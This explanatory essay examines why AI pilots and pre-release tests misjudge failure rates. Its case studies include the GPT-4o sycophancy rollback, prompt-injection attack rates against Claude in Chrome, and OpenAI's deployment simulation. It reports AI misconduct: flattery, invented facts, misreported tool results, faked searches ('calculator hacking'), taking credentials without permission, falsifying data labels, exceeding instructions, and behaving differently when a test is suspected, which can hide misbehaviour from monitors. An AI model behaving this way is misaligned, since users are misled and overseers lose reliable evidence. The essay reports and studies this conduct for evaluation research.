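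The closest equivalent in AI is a randomised comparison of two models within a pilot. The new model's advantage could shrink or grow at the next hundred sites. Allcott points out that organisations willing to test new ideas may already have other good programmes, which leaves less for a new one to improve. Similarly, a safer model might help a firm with careful staff much less than a careless one. The Opower figures therefore can't be used to adjust an AI pilot's results, but they are a strong reason not to treat several successful pilots as proof that the next site will do as well.

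### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. The update had done well in a comparison test with real users.

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on a small number of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

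The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), differs slightly. It acknowledges that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but says they were more concerned about tone and style and that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against good test scores and a good response from users, and chose to release the update.

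The rollout of the GPT‑4o update began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them too much. When one jokingly asked whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, the model answered that it had potential. OpenAI also found more serious problems: the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided the update was not good enough. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

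The comparison test could have misled OpenAI because the users in it were unlike other users, or because the company measured the wrong things.

OpenAI has described the test users only as a small number of its users, so it is hard to tell how much their selection contributed. If OpenAI picked them at random, they would have resembled other users and selection would explain little, but few of them would have been among the people most at risk. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 70 people in a test of 100,000. Time may also have played a part, since the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

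The evidence that OpenAI measured the wrong things is stronger. The test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs ratings as a reward in training the update, so it had trained the model partly to win the same kind of approval that it then used to judge the result.

A better sample might have made HH look more successful. Some of the people ChatGPT harmed that spring returned to it every day for many hours, so including more of them could have raised the usage figures. The sceptical staff were a tiny, unrepresentative group, but they were judging how the model behaved, while the user test measured how much people liked it.

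Comparing HH with the version already in use also could not have shown that both were too eager to please. Sam Altman later said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, which included the version that the company restored.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promising to block releases over bad behaviour even when user tests look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could give feedback before some releases. These volunteers may well be less like the public than randomly chosen users, but they can explain what bothers them about a model, which can't be learned from counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

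The same weakness affects any pilot that a developer judges by its usage figures. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the metrics companies already collect, such as clicks, response times, retention and task completion, show whether a deployed system meets the company's goals. These metrics don't show whether the system helps users check its answers, or how much of the work of correcting misunderstandings it leaves to them. None of the 16 standard benchmarks the researchers examined scored whether a model helps its user verify an answer, either.

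This argument concerns the metrics that companies usually collect, but Vishwarupe and colleagues did not test it on company data. The GPT-4o update supports it, though a developer could fix much of the problem by scoring sycophancy in the user test.

Their experiment also raises a problem for staged releases. They gave three models the same instructions to help users check answers, and scored the results from 0 to 2. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. The experiment used only 60 transcripts per model, but the difference was large. A developer that changes its system prompt between the pilot and the release can't rely on experience with another model to predict the effect.

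### Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for a user. Its main danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page or an email to make the model act against the user's wishes.

The Claude for Chrome pilot began in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan, which cost up to $200 a month, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* (2025). In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic asked for trusted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It blocked Claude from financial, adult and pirated-content sites, so someone who mainly wanted help with online banking would have had little reason to join. It also advised testers to avoid sites with legal, medical or other sensitive information,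 and Claude asked for confirmation before risky actions such as purchases.

Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers as a beta in November 2025, and by its general release in 2026 it was available on every paid plan. By then, both the users and the conditions of use had changed. Users no longer had to approve every action, because Claude could approve those it judged safe, and a classifier checked each action before it ran. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that Claude now asks permission before visiting financial sites, which it could not visit in the pilot. The company still strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts or process medical information, but some users will presumably do so anyway.

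The rates in the table come from the pilot announcement, a November 2025 update by Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

| Stage | Attacks used | Model and safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Without the new safeguards | 23.6% |
| Pilot, August 2025 | The same cases | With the new safeguards | 11.2% |
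| Wider trial, November 2025 | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| General release, 2026 | Test set first developed for the pilot | Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 without added safeguards | 0% |
| General release, 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | Opus 4.5 without added safeguards | 17.6% |
| General release, 2026 | The same stronger attacks | Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
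| General release, 2026 | The same stronger attacks | Opus 5 without added safeguards | 3.8% |
| General release, 2026 | The same stronger attacks | Opus 5 with current safeguards | 0% |

These rates all come from attack tests rather than from pilot users. The pilot-stage tests also used a mode in which Claude asks for confirmation less often. Users asked to approve each risky action would probably have stopped some of the attacks that succeeded in that mode.

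Anthropic retired the older test set because none of its attacks succeeded against the newest models. It also ran the old Opus 4.5 on the stronger attacks. With the safeguards available in November 2025, that model failed 1.4% of the time on the older test and 16.7% on the newer one. Anthropic had also changed the grading and some of the model's settings between the two tests. But the new grading produces fewer false positives, which would lower the rate, so the stronger attacks are the most likely reason for the twelvefold increase. The 1.4% figure understated how often a skilled attacker could succeed against people using the extension that November.

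Anthropic said it started the pilot because internal tests could not reproduce the full variety of requests, websites and malicious content in real browsing. It now trains Claude on a growing library of attacks, some of which it found by monitoring real use. Its announcements don't give the rate at which users encounter these types of attack, so readers can't work out a user's risk from a figure such as 3.8%.

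How often users encounter attacks also depends on how many people use the extension. Suppose an attacker plants instructions on a web page. If one visitor uses the extension and attacks succeed 11% of the time, the attacker can expect about 0.1 successes. If a thousand visitors use it and better safeguards have cut the success rate to 1%, the attacker can expect ten. Attackers then have much more reason to target the extension, even though each attack is far less likely to succeed.

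### Google's AI Overviews

A long trial with many users can still miss what happens after release. AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in Google's search results, began as an opt-in experiment in May 2023, and Google started testing them on a subset of other users in March 2024, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*. People had already used the feature billions of times when Google extended it to everyone in the United States in May 2024, according to Google's *Generative AI in Search*.

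Soon after Google released AI Overviews, odd answers spread on social media. One drew on satire about how many rocks a person should eat, and others drew on sarcastic forum posts like those recommending glue to keep cheese on pizza. In its explanation, *AI Overviews*, Google said it had tested the feature with red teams, typical searches and a share of real search traffic. But practically nobody had searched for the rock question before the screenshots went viral, and some of the new searches seemed designed to produce errors. The release had changed what people typed, so even a perfect sample of earlier searches would have missed some of these failures.

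Google found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. An analysis by the start-up Oumi for the New York Times found AI Overviews accurate about 90% of the time, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Both figures could be right, because the violations cover harmful or obscene material, and most wrong answers contain neither.

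### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has two pilots in which human supervision is due to loosen as the number of patients grows. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI instead of doctors to write acne prescriptions there. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, then reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after the AI has sent them. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

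The pilot is open to Utah adults with mild to moderate acne, and the AI can choose from eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that it excludes people who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system. Patients also select themselves by paying about $5 a month and uploading photographs of their faces. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser said he hopes to one day include patients as young as 13. The pilot's results would not show how well the AI treats those younger patients.

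Looser supervision also reduces the number of mistakes found. If 1% of the AI's prescriptions are wrong, physicians who review all of 1,000 prescriptions will find up to ten mistakes, but physicians who review a random 10% will find about one. The count would fall by about 90% even though the AI had not improved. Nolla has to report how often the AI's decisions agree with those of the reviewing physicians, and this rate avoids the problem if the company picks the prescriptions for review at random.

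An older Utah pilot has published some results. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions. In the first five months it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For the other 9% of recommendations, or six or seven of every 100 requests, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

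Under the plan described in JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, clinicians review the first 250 renewals for each class of drug. During this phase, a physician can get the missing information before approving the renewal. After that, the AI may approve renewals in that class itself, subject to sampling and audits. If the AI has not improved by then, those six or seven requests will go through without the extra information. Slides from the State of Utah describe the risk in the disagreement cases as generally mild, so the harm may be small.

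The 91% figure is uncertain. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. The state has since begun an independent review, which would be most useful if it also covered renewals that the AI approves on its own, since the published results all come from the supervised phase.

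### What a pilot shows well

A pilot can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. The testers began thanking it more often, and when the testing ended they told it "I'll miss you". The voice feature led to the company's first study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional well-being. The testers' reactions were worth investigating even if later users would not react the same way.

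A pilot also gives a good estimate of the failure rate for people like its participants, as long as the product and its supervision stay the same. If physicians agree with Nolla's AI in 95% of the first few hundred cases, that is decent evidence about the next few hundred adults in Utah who pay for the app. It is weaker evidence about adults who would use the app only if it were free. If a developer publishes who took part, what they could do and who supervised them, readers can decide which later users the rate applies to.

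### Giving access at random

Assigning access at random would remove most of the bias that comes from picking sites and waiting for volunteers. The developer lists everyone its claim should cover, such as all accounts on its paid plans, and randomly picks who gets the new model first. It switches them to the new model without waiting for them to apply. A second random group keeps the old model, and the developer measures the same failures in both groups over the same period. The failure rate in the first group is an estimate for the whole list, and the difference between the groups shows the effect of the new model.

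A pilot can underestimate a model's failure rate if users can decline to take part, even when they are chosen at random. In the earlier example, 90% of a chatbot's users are ordinary, 8% are in distress and 2% are hostile, and the true failure rate is 0.65%. If the developer switches the model on for 1,000 randomly chosen users, it can expect 6.5 failures, which gives the correct rate. If it instead invites those 1,000 users, and 60% of the ordinary ones accept but only 30% of the distressed and 10% of the hostile ones, the pilot has about 566 users and an expected failure rate of 0.25%. That is less than half the true rate, because the users most likely to trigger failures were the least likely to accept.

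Opower largely avoided this because it sent letters to all the households it had selected unless they opted out. Only about 0.6% opted out in the first year of an average programme. An AI developer could likewise report the share of people who switch a new model off, and still count the failures those people had before switching it off.

When a pilot runs at hospitals or companies, the developer has to randomise the sites as well. It can group them by size or type and draw some from each group, so that the sample includes small clinics as well as large teaching hospitals. But sites can refuse to take part. Evaluators of American job-training centres in the 1980s had planned to choose sites at random, but only 16 of the 200 centres they approached agreed. Allcott suggests putting extra effort into recruiting reluctant sites, since they may differ from willing ones in ways that nobody has measured.

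Randomisation can't include people who will sign up only after general release, or attackers who are waiting for more victims. It would not have fixed the GPT-4o test if OpenAI had kept the same measures. There is also an ethical objection to giving an unproven model to people in distress without asking them. A developer can reduce the risk to such users by starting with volunteers, fixing the serious faults they find, and only then giving the model to a random 1% of users.

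The volunteers' failure rate would probably still be too low, but the developer could compare it with the random group's rate to see by how much. If it recruited volunteers the same way for the next pilot, it would have some idea of how much to distrust their results.

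## Predicting failure rates from recorded user conversations

Giving a new model to randomly chosen users can measure its failure rate well, but those users have to put up with the failures. Deployment simulation, which has the new model answer recorded conversations, is meant to estimate that rate before release, without needing volunteers or requiring the company to guess what people will ask.

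### From an old conversation to a forecast

Williams and colleagues first draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeping each conversation up to and including the chosen message. For example, a user might ask the old model about trains to York, get an answer, and then ask how long the journey takes on a Sunday. If the researchers draw the Sunday question, they keep both questions and the old model's answer to the first.

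The new model then writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to the real product. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the company doesn't yet track. The researchers add any important ones to their list, then freeze the grader's instructions for recognising each behaviour. The forecast is the share of replies that the grader marks as bad. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with it and compare the two rates.

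In the weighted sum, the share of each kind of conversation comes from the old model's traffic, and the failure rate within each kind comes from the new model. The forecast is reliable if people keep having similar conversations after the release and the model behaves the same way in the replay as in the product.

Only the last reply comes from the new model, so the replay can't show how users would respond to it over a long conversation. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. The sampling is also by message rather than by user, so someone who sends 1,000 messages counts 1,000 times as much as someone who sends one.

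There is little evidence about how well the audit finds new faults. Williams and colleagues showed that, before GPT-5.1 came out, it would have caught "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. This was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the evidence is one retrospective success with a fairly common fault.

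OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a harder trial of a related monitor, which rates the misbehaviour of coding agents from 0 to 4. To imitate a new kind of fault, OpenAI removed the description of a known kind from the monitor's instructions. Of the cases it had previously rated 3, the monitor still rated 95% at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed most of the cases previously rated 3.

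### Results from four GPT-5 releases

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before they answer. About 700,000 of the roughly 1.3 million conversations were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of the others. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished work.

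The researchers compared their forecasts with two kinds that require fewer resources. One used OpenAI's hard prompts, which cover nine of the disallowed categories. The other assumed that each behaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model.

The four releases allow three comparisons between one model and the next. In the nine categories that the hard prompts cover, the rate in real traffic rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes of that size.

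The hard prompts did badly partly because of extremism. No model failed any of the hard extremism prompts, so they predicted no change, and the researchers counted this as a miss all three times. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the hard prompts in 7. The misses are fair, because a test that no model fails can't predict change. But extremism was very rare in real traffic, at no more than 4.6 cases per 100,000 replies, so its apparent changes rest on few cases. With small changes included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 comparisons and the hard prompts in 16.

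According to the GPT-5.4 system card, the new model did worse than GPT-5.2 on hard prompts in four categories, but pre-release estimates had it doing better in ordinary traffic. When Williams and colleagues measured real traffic after the release, GPT-5.4 had the higher failure rate in all four categories, as it had on the hard prompts. The rates for three of the categories are below, in cases per 100,000.

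| Category | Card's estimate: GPT-5.2 | Card's estimate: GPT-5.4 | Real traffic: GPT-5.2 | Real traffic: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 55.9 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 59.5 | 47.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 27.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 39.0 |

The rise in harassment is small enough to be chance, but hate roughly doubled. An improved version of the simulation later correctly predicted the rises in hate and in sexual content involving minors, but it still predicted slight falls in harassment and in other sexual content. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are therefore not good evidence that a model can get worse on hard prompts while getting better in ordinary use.

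### Was it better than assuming no change?

In their main test, which used GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that simulation had no overall advantage over reusing GPT-5.2's rates. They scored each forecast by how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true. Simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. These are some of its best and worst results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

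| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real traffic | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of misreported tool results tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted, whereas reusing the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three. The simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would become less than half as common, but they became more common.

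Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes the no-change forecast hard to beat. Simulation beat it for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't help a developer much before release, when nobody knows which rates will change. The developer can see only which changes the simulation predicts. In the published figures, the simulation's forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for 8 behaviours, and it beat the no-change forecast for only 4 of them.

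The typical forecast was fairly close to the real rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would typically mean a real rate of about 7 or 15. The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, but some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, so any forecast that roughly separates the common ones from the rare ones will have a high correlation.

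The GPT-5.4 forecasts were more often too low than too high. For disallowed content, they were too low in eight of the 11 categories, too high in two and correct in one. A developer using these forecasts to decide whether a model meets a safety limit should leave a generous margin.

### How blind the GPT-5.4 forecasts were

A forecast is most convincing when it is published before anyone can know the result. Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they registered new forecasts. The two-week measurement period had ended more than three weeks earlier, but they report that nobody on the team looked at the results until April 21. The revised forecasts were therefore made after the release, and readers have to take the team's word that they were blind to the outcome.

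The date of the original forecasts is slightly unclear. According to the paper, March 6 was before the release, but the measurement period was supposed to begin seven days after release and began on March 12, which implies a release on March 5. This makes little practical difference, since the measurement period hadn't started by March 6.

After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes. It had calculated the hard-prompt forecasts wrongly, and correcting them improved them. It had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. The table gives the *p*-value at each stage. This is the chance of a result at least this favourable to simulation if simulation were no better than the method it was compared with.

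| Stage | Simulation against hard prompts | Simulation against no change |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts, March 6 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Revised forecasts, April 20 | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| After the corrections | 0.047 | 0.66 |

The original forecasts didn't clearly beat either rival. The final result against hard prompts just passes the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say readers should not treat it as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome. They published all three stages, so readers can see how much the result depended on the changes.

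Only four of the 13 comparisons behind the 92% figure, those involving GPT-5.4, were blind forecasts. The researchers worked out the other nine after the real rates were available. Simulation was right on all four blind forecasts, and the hard prompts were right on two. A forum post by Williams and colleagues attributes the 92% figure to the GPT-5.4 study alone, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

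### Changed conversations and an unfaithful test environment

A forecast can be wrong because users started having different conversations or because the replay didn't reproduce the product properly. Once GPT-5.4 had its own traffic, Williams and colleagues could separate these errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had really had with GPT-5.4. In that replay the conversations are right, so any remaining error comes from the test environment. The ratio of forecast to real rate then splits into two parts:

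forecast / real rate = (forecast / same-traffic replay) × (same-traffic replay / real rate)

Suppose the forecast is 15 cases per 100,000, the replay on the model's own traffic gives 10, and the real rate is 20. The unfaithful environment halved the rate, from 20 to 10, and differences between the old and new conversations raised it by half, to 15. Because the errors partly cancelled, the forecast is three-quarters of the real rate, which is closer than either error alone would have left it.

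For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the test environment. If the environment had been perfectly realistic, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that the tests ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed this. OpenAI considers the result good news because engineers can make a test environment more realistic, but they can't stop users from changing what they ask.

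That optimism is justified for releases like these, which came a few months apart and did broadly the same job, but it may not be for a model that lets people do something quite new. The team also thinks it could reduce the error caused by changes in users' conversations by sampling only the most recent traffic. It had sampled from long periods to cover more kinds of use.

### Coding agents and later releases

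Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model can act. A coding agent may make hundreds of requests to files, programs and websites, and each response affects what it does next. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to simulate these responses.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a judge, also an AI model, a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a collection of past requests and answers, and read-only access to network services. The team had improved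 the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might spot the simulated sessions more often.

In September 2026, OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). One such action was taking a password-like credential from a running service without permission. Astra was, however, flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

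Astra's lead could partly come from how OpenAI detected misaligned behaviour. The monitor read the model's reasoning to find it, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is often shorter and reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's. If the monitor missed more of Astra's bad actions, the real gap would be smaller than the measured one. OpenAI also says that the results are a better guide to risk inside the company than to how the public will experience the model. OpenAI's engineers are not typical users, and they work on unusual code.

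OpenAI hasn't always completed the final step of checking its forecasts against what happened. In the GPT-5.5 card, from April, it called the method experimental and said some estimates had significant biases. It forecast an increase in fabricated facts but suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms. By July, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. It said it would prioritize making such checks possible in future. Running the old procedure alongside the new one for a release would probably be enough to allow them.

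For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed the same GPT-5.5 conversations with both the new model and GPT-5.5, then compared the two simulated rates. This cancels any distortion that affects both models equally. When OpenAI checked the GPT-5.5 replay against that model's real traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.5 in the earlier study. But the 1.2 figure leaves out the error from changed conversations, so it doesn't show that the forecasts for Sol were that accurate.

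Besides the rise in sexual content, OpenAI predicted that bad responses on mental health would fall by roughly 40%, from about 0.03% to 0.02%. Its statistical test allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and did not correct for testing several categories. With ten categories and no real changes, the test would flag about one on average.

### Conversations missing from the sample

Replaying real traffic keeps the developer from choosing the test questions, but the sample still excludes temporary chats, conversations with files, conversations from users who opted out of data use, and employee, business and programming traffic.

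Some of these exclusions are probably correlated with failure. People who want to discuss an illness, an affair or a crime have more reason than most to choose a temporary chat or opt out of data use. Someone who uploads a contract may get errors that never arise in a conversation without files. For most behaviours, neither the size nor the direction of the resulting bias is known.

Suppose the excluded conversations make up 20% of the total, and the model gives disallowed answers in 100 per 100,000 of them but in 40 per 100,000 of the rest. The overall rate is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52 per 100,000. A perfect replay of the eligible conversations would give an estimate of 40, which is 23% too low. Replaying more eligible conversations wouldn't reduce this error, as Meng's identity implies.

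The check after release wouldn't reveal this error either, because Williams and colleagues measured the "real" rate on traffic with the same exclusions. In this example, the forecast and the check would both come to 40, so the forecast would look perfect. The accuracy figures therefore apply only to the eligible traffic. To learn about the rest, OpenAI could ask a business customer to run the grader on its own conversations and send back only the counts.

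A faulty grader can also make a wrong forecast look accurate. If it misses half of all fabricated facts in both the replay and the real traffic, the forecast and the measured rate will agree, but both will be half the true rate. For some behaviours, the grader also relies on the model's reasoning to judge what the model intended, so the method may get worse as models reveal less of their reasoning.

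Old conversations can't include uses that only become possible with a new model's abilities. If a model is the first that can reliably manage someone's investments, few people will have asked its predecessor to do so. Google had this problem on a small scale when its AI Overviews became famous for advice on eating rocks and people began searching for it. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method works when a model's abilities jump suddenly.

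Users may also change their habits gradually in response to a model's manner. Replaying old conversations with the GPT-4o update of April 2025 might have exposed its flattery, if OpenAI had graded for that, but it would not have shown how many people would return every day because of the flattery.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling.

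### Evaluation awareness

Even a test with perfectly representative questions can give the wrong failure rate if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, threatens external validity separately from selection bias, which comes from choosing unrepresentative cases.

To measure whether GPT-5.2 could tell it was being tested, Williams and colleagues gave its complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also used monitors to search GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how someone might grade or oversee it, which researchers call metagaming.

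| Measure | Real traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning mentions grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

The detector labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. The other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. The detector seemed to recognise traditional tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Real conversations mislabelled as tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

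A detector's ability to spot a test when asked doesn't establish that the model noticed it while working. The rates at which the model mentioned tests in its own reasoning are more direct evidence, and they are lower. They could understate how often the model noticed tests, since it might recognise one without writing that down.

To see what awareness could do to a failure rate, let *a* be the share of cases in which the model thinks it is in a test. Then

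measured rate = *a* × (failure rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *a*) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 1% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 99% of traditional test cases, the measured failure rate is about 0.11%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of ordinary conversations, its failure rate there is about 0.96%, nearly nine times as high. If suspecting a test didn't change the model's behaviour, both rates would be the same.

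Researchers have some evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, it has already influenced the results of alignment tests on models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. Williams and colleagues looked at cases where GPT-5.2 mentioned being in a test, and found that monitors judged this to have affected its decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. The monitors based these judgements on the model's reasoning, which can suggest a cause but doesn't prove one. A better experiment would change only the cues that suggest a test and compare what the model does.

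A model's awareness that it is being tested can raise its measured failure rate as well as lower it. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its simulated exercises were real. If it attacked outside targets only because it correctly thought the targets were fake, the exercises would overstate the danger. But a model that wrongly thinks it is in a simulation may do real damage. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

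In one of Apollo Research's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests as a whole, however, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

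Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, explains that if a model often knows when it is being audited and can hide its misbehaviour, auditors shouldn't expect to catch it even if it is badly misaligned, so a clean result may mean little. Redwood suggests measuring both abilities directly to decide how far to trust an audit. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI's warning that if Astra tried to underperform secretly on a test, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

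Realistic replays make models less likely to notice that they are being tested, but don't always prevent it. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mixture of models, so the difference may be due to the models rather than the simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, similar to the 53% across all tasks. Stated awareness of a test therefore doesn't explain why Astra had fewer flags, though unstated awareness still could.

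*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys other remedies. Developers can keep information about tests out of the training data or try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. Suppression might make a test more informative, but the developer would then be testing a slightly altered model.

### WildChat, a public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the conversations. Users knew that strangers might read what they typed, so they may have avoided private subjects. Many conversations are also short. In the sample OpenAI used, about two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

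Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to predict how often each model would show given behaviours in real ChatGPT traffic. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An outsider could use WildChat to tell a common fault from a rare one, but should be cautious about using it to rank two similar models.

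Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the conversations were two to three years old and no model behaved that way when people wrote them. This is encouraging because it shows that old conversations can bring out a new fault if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

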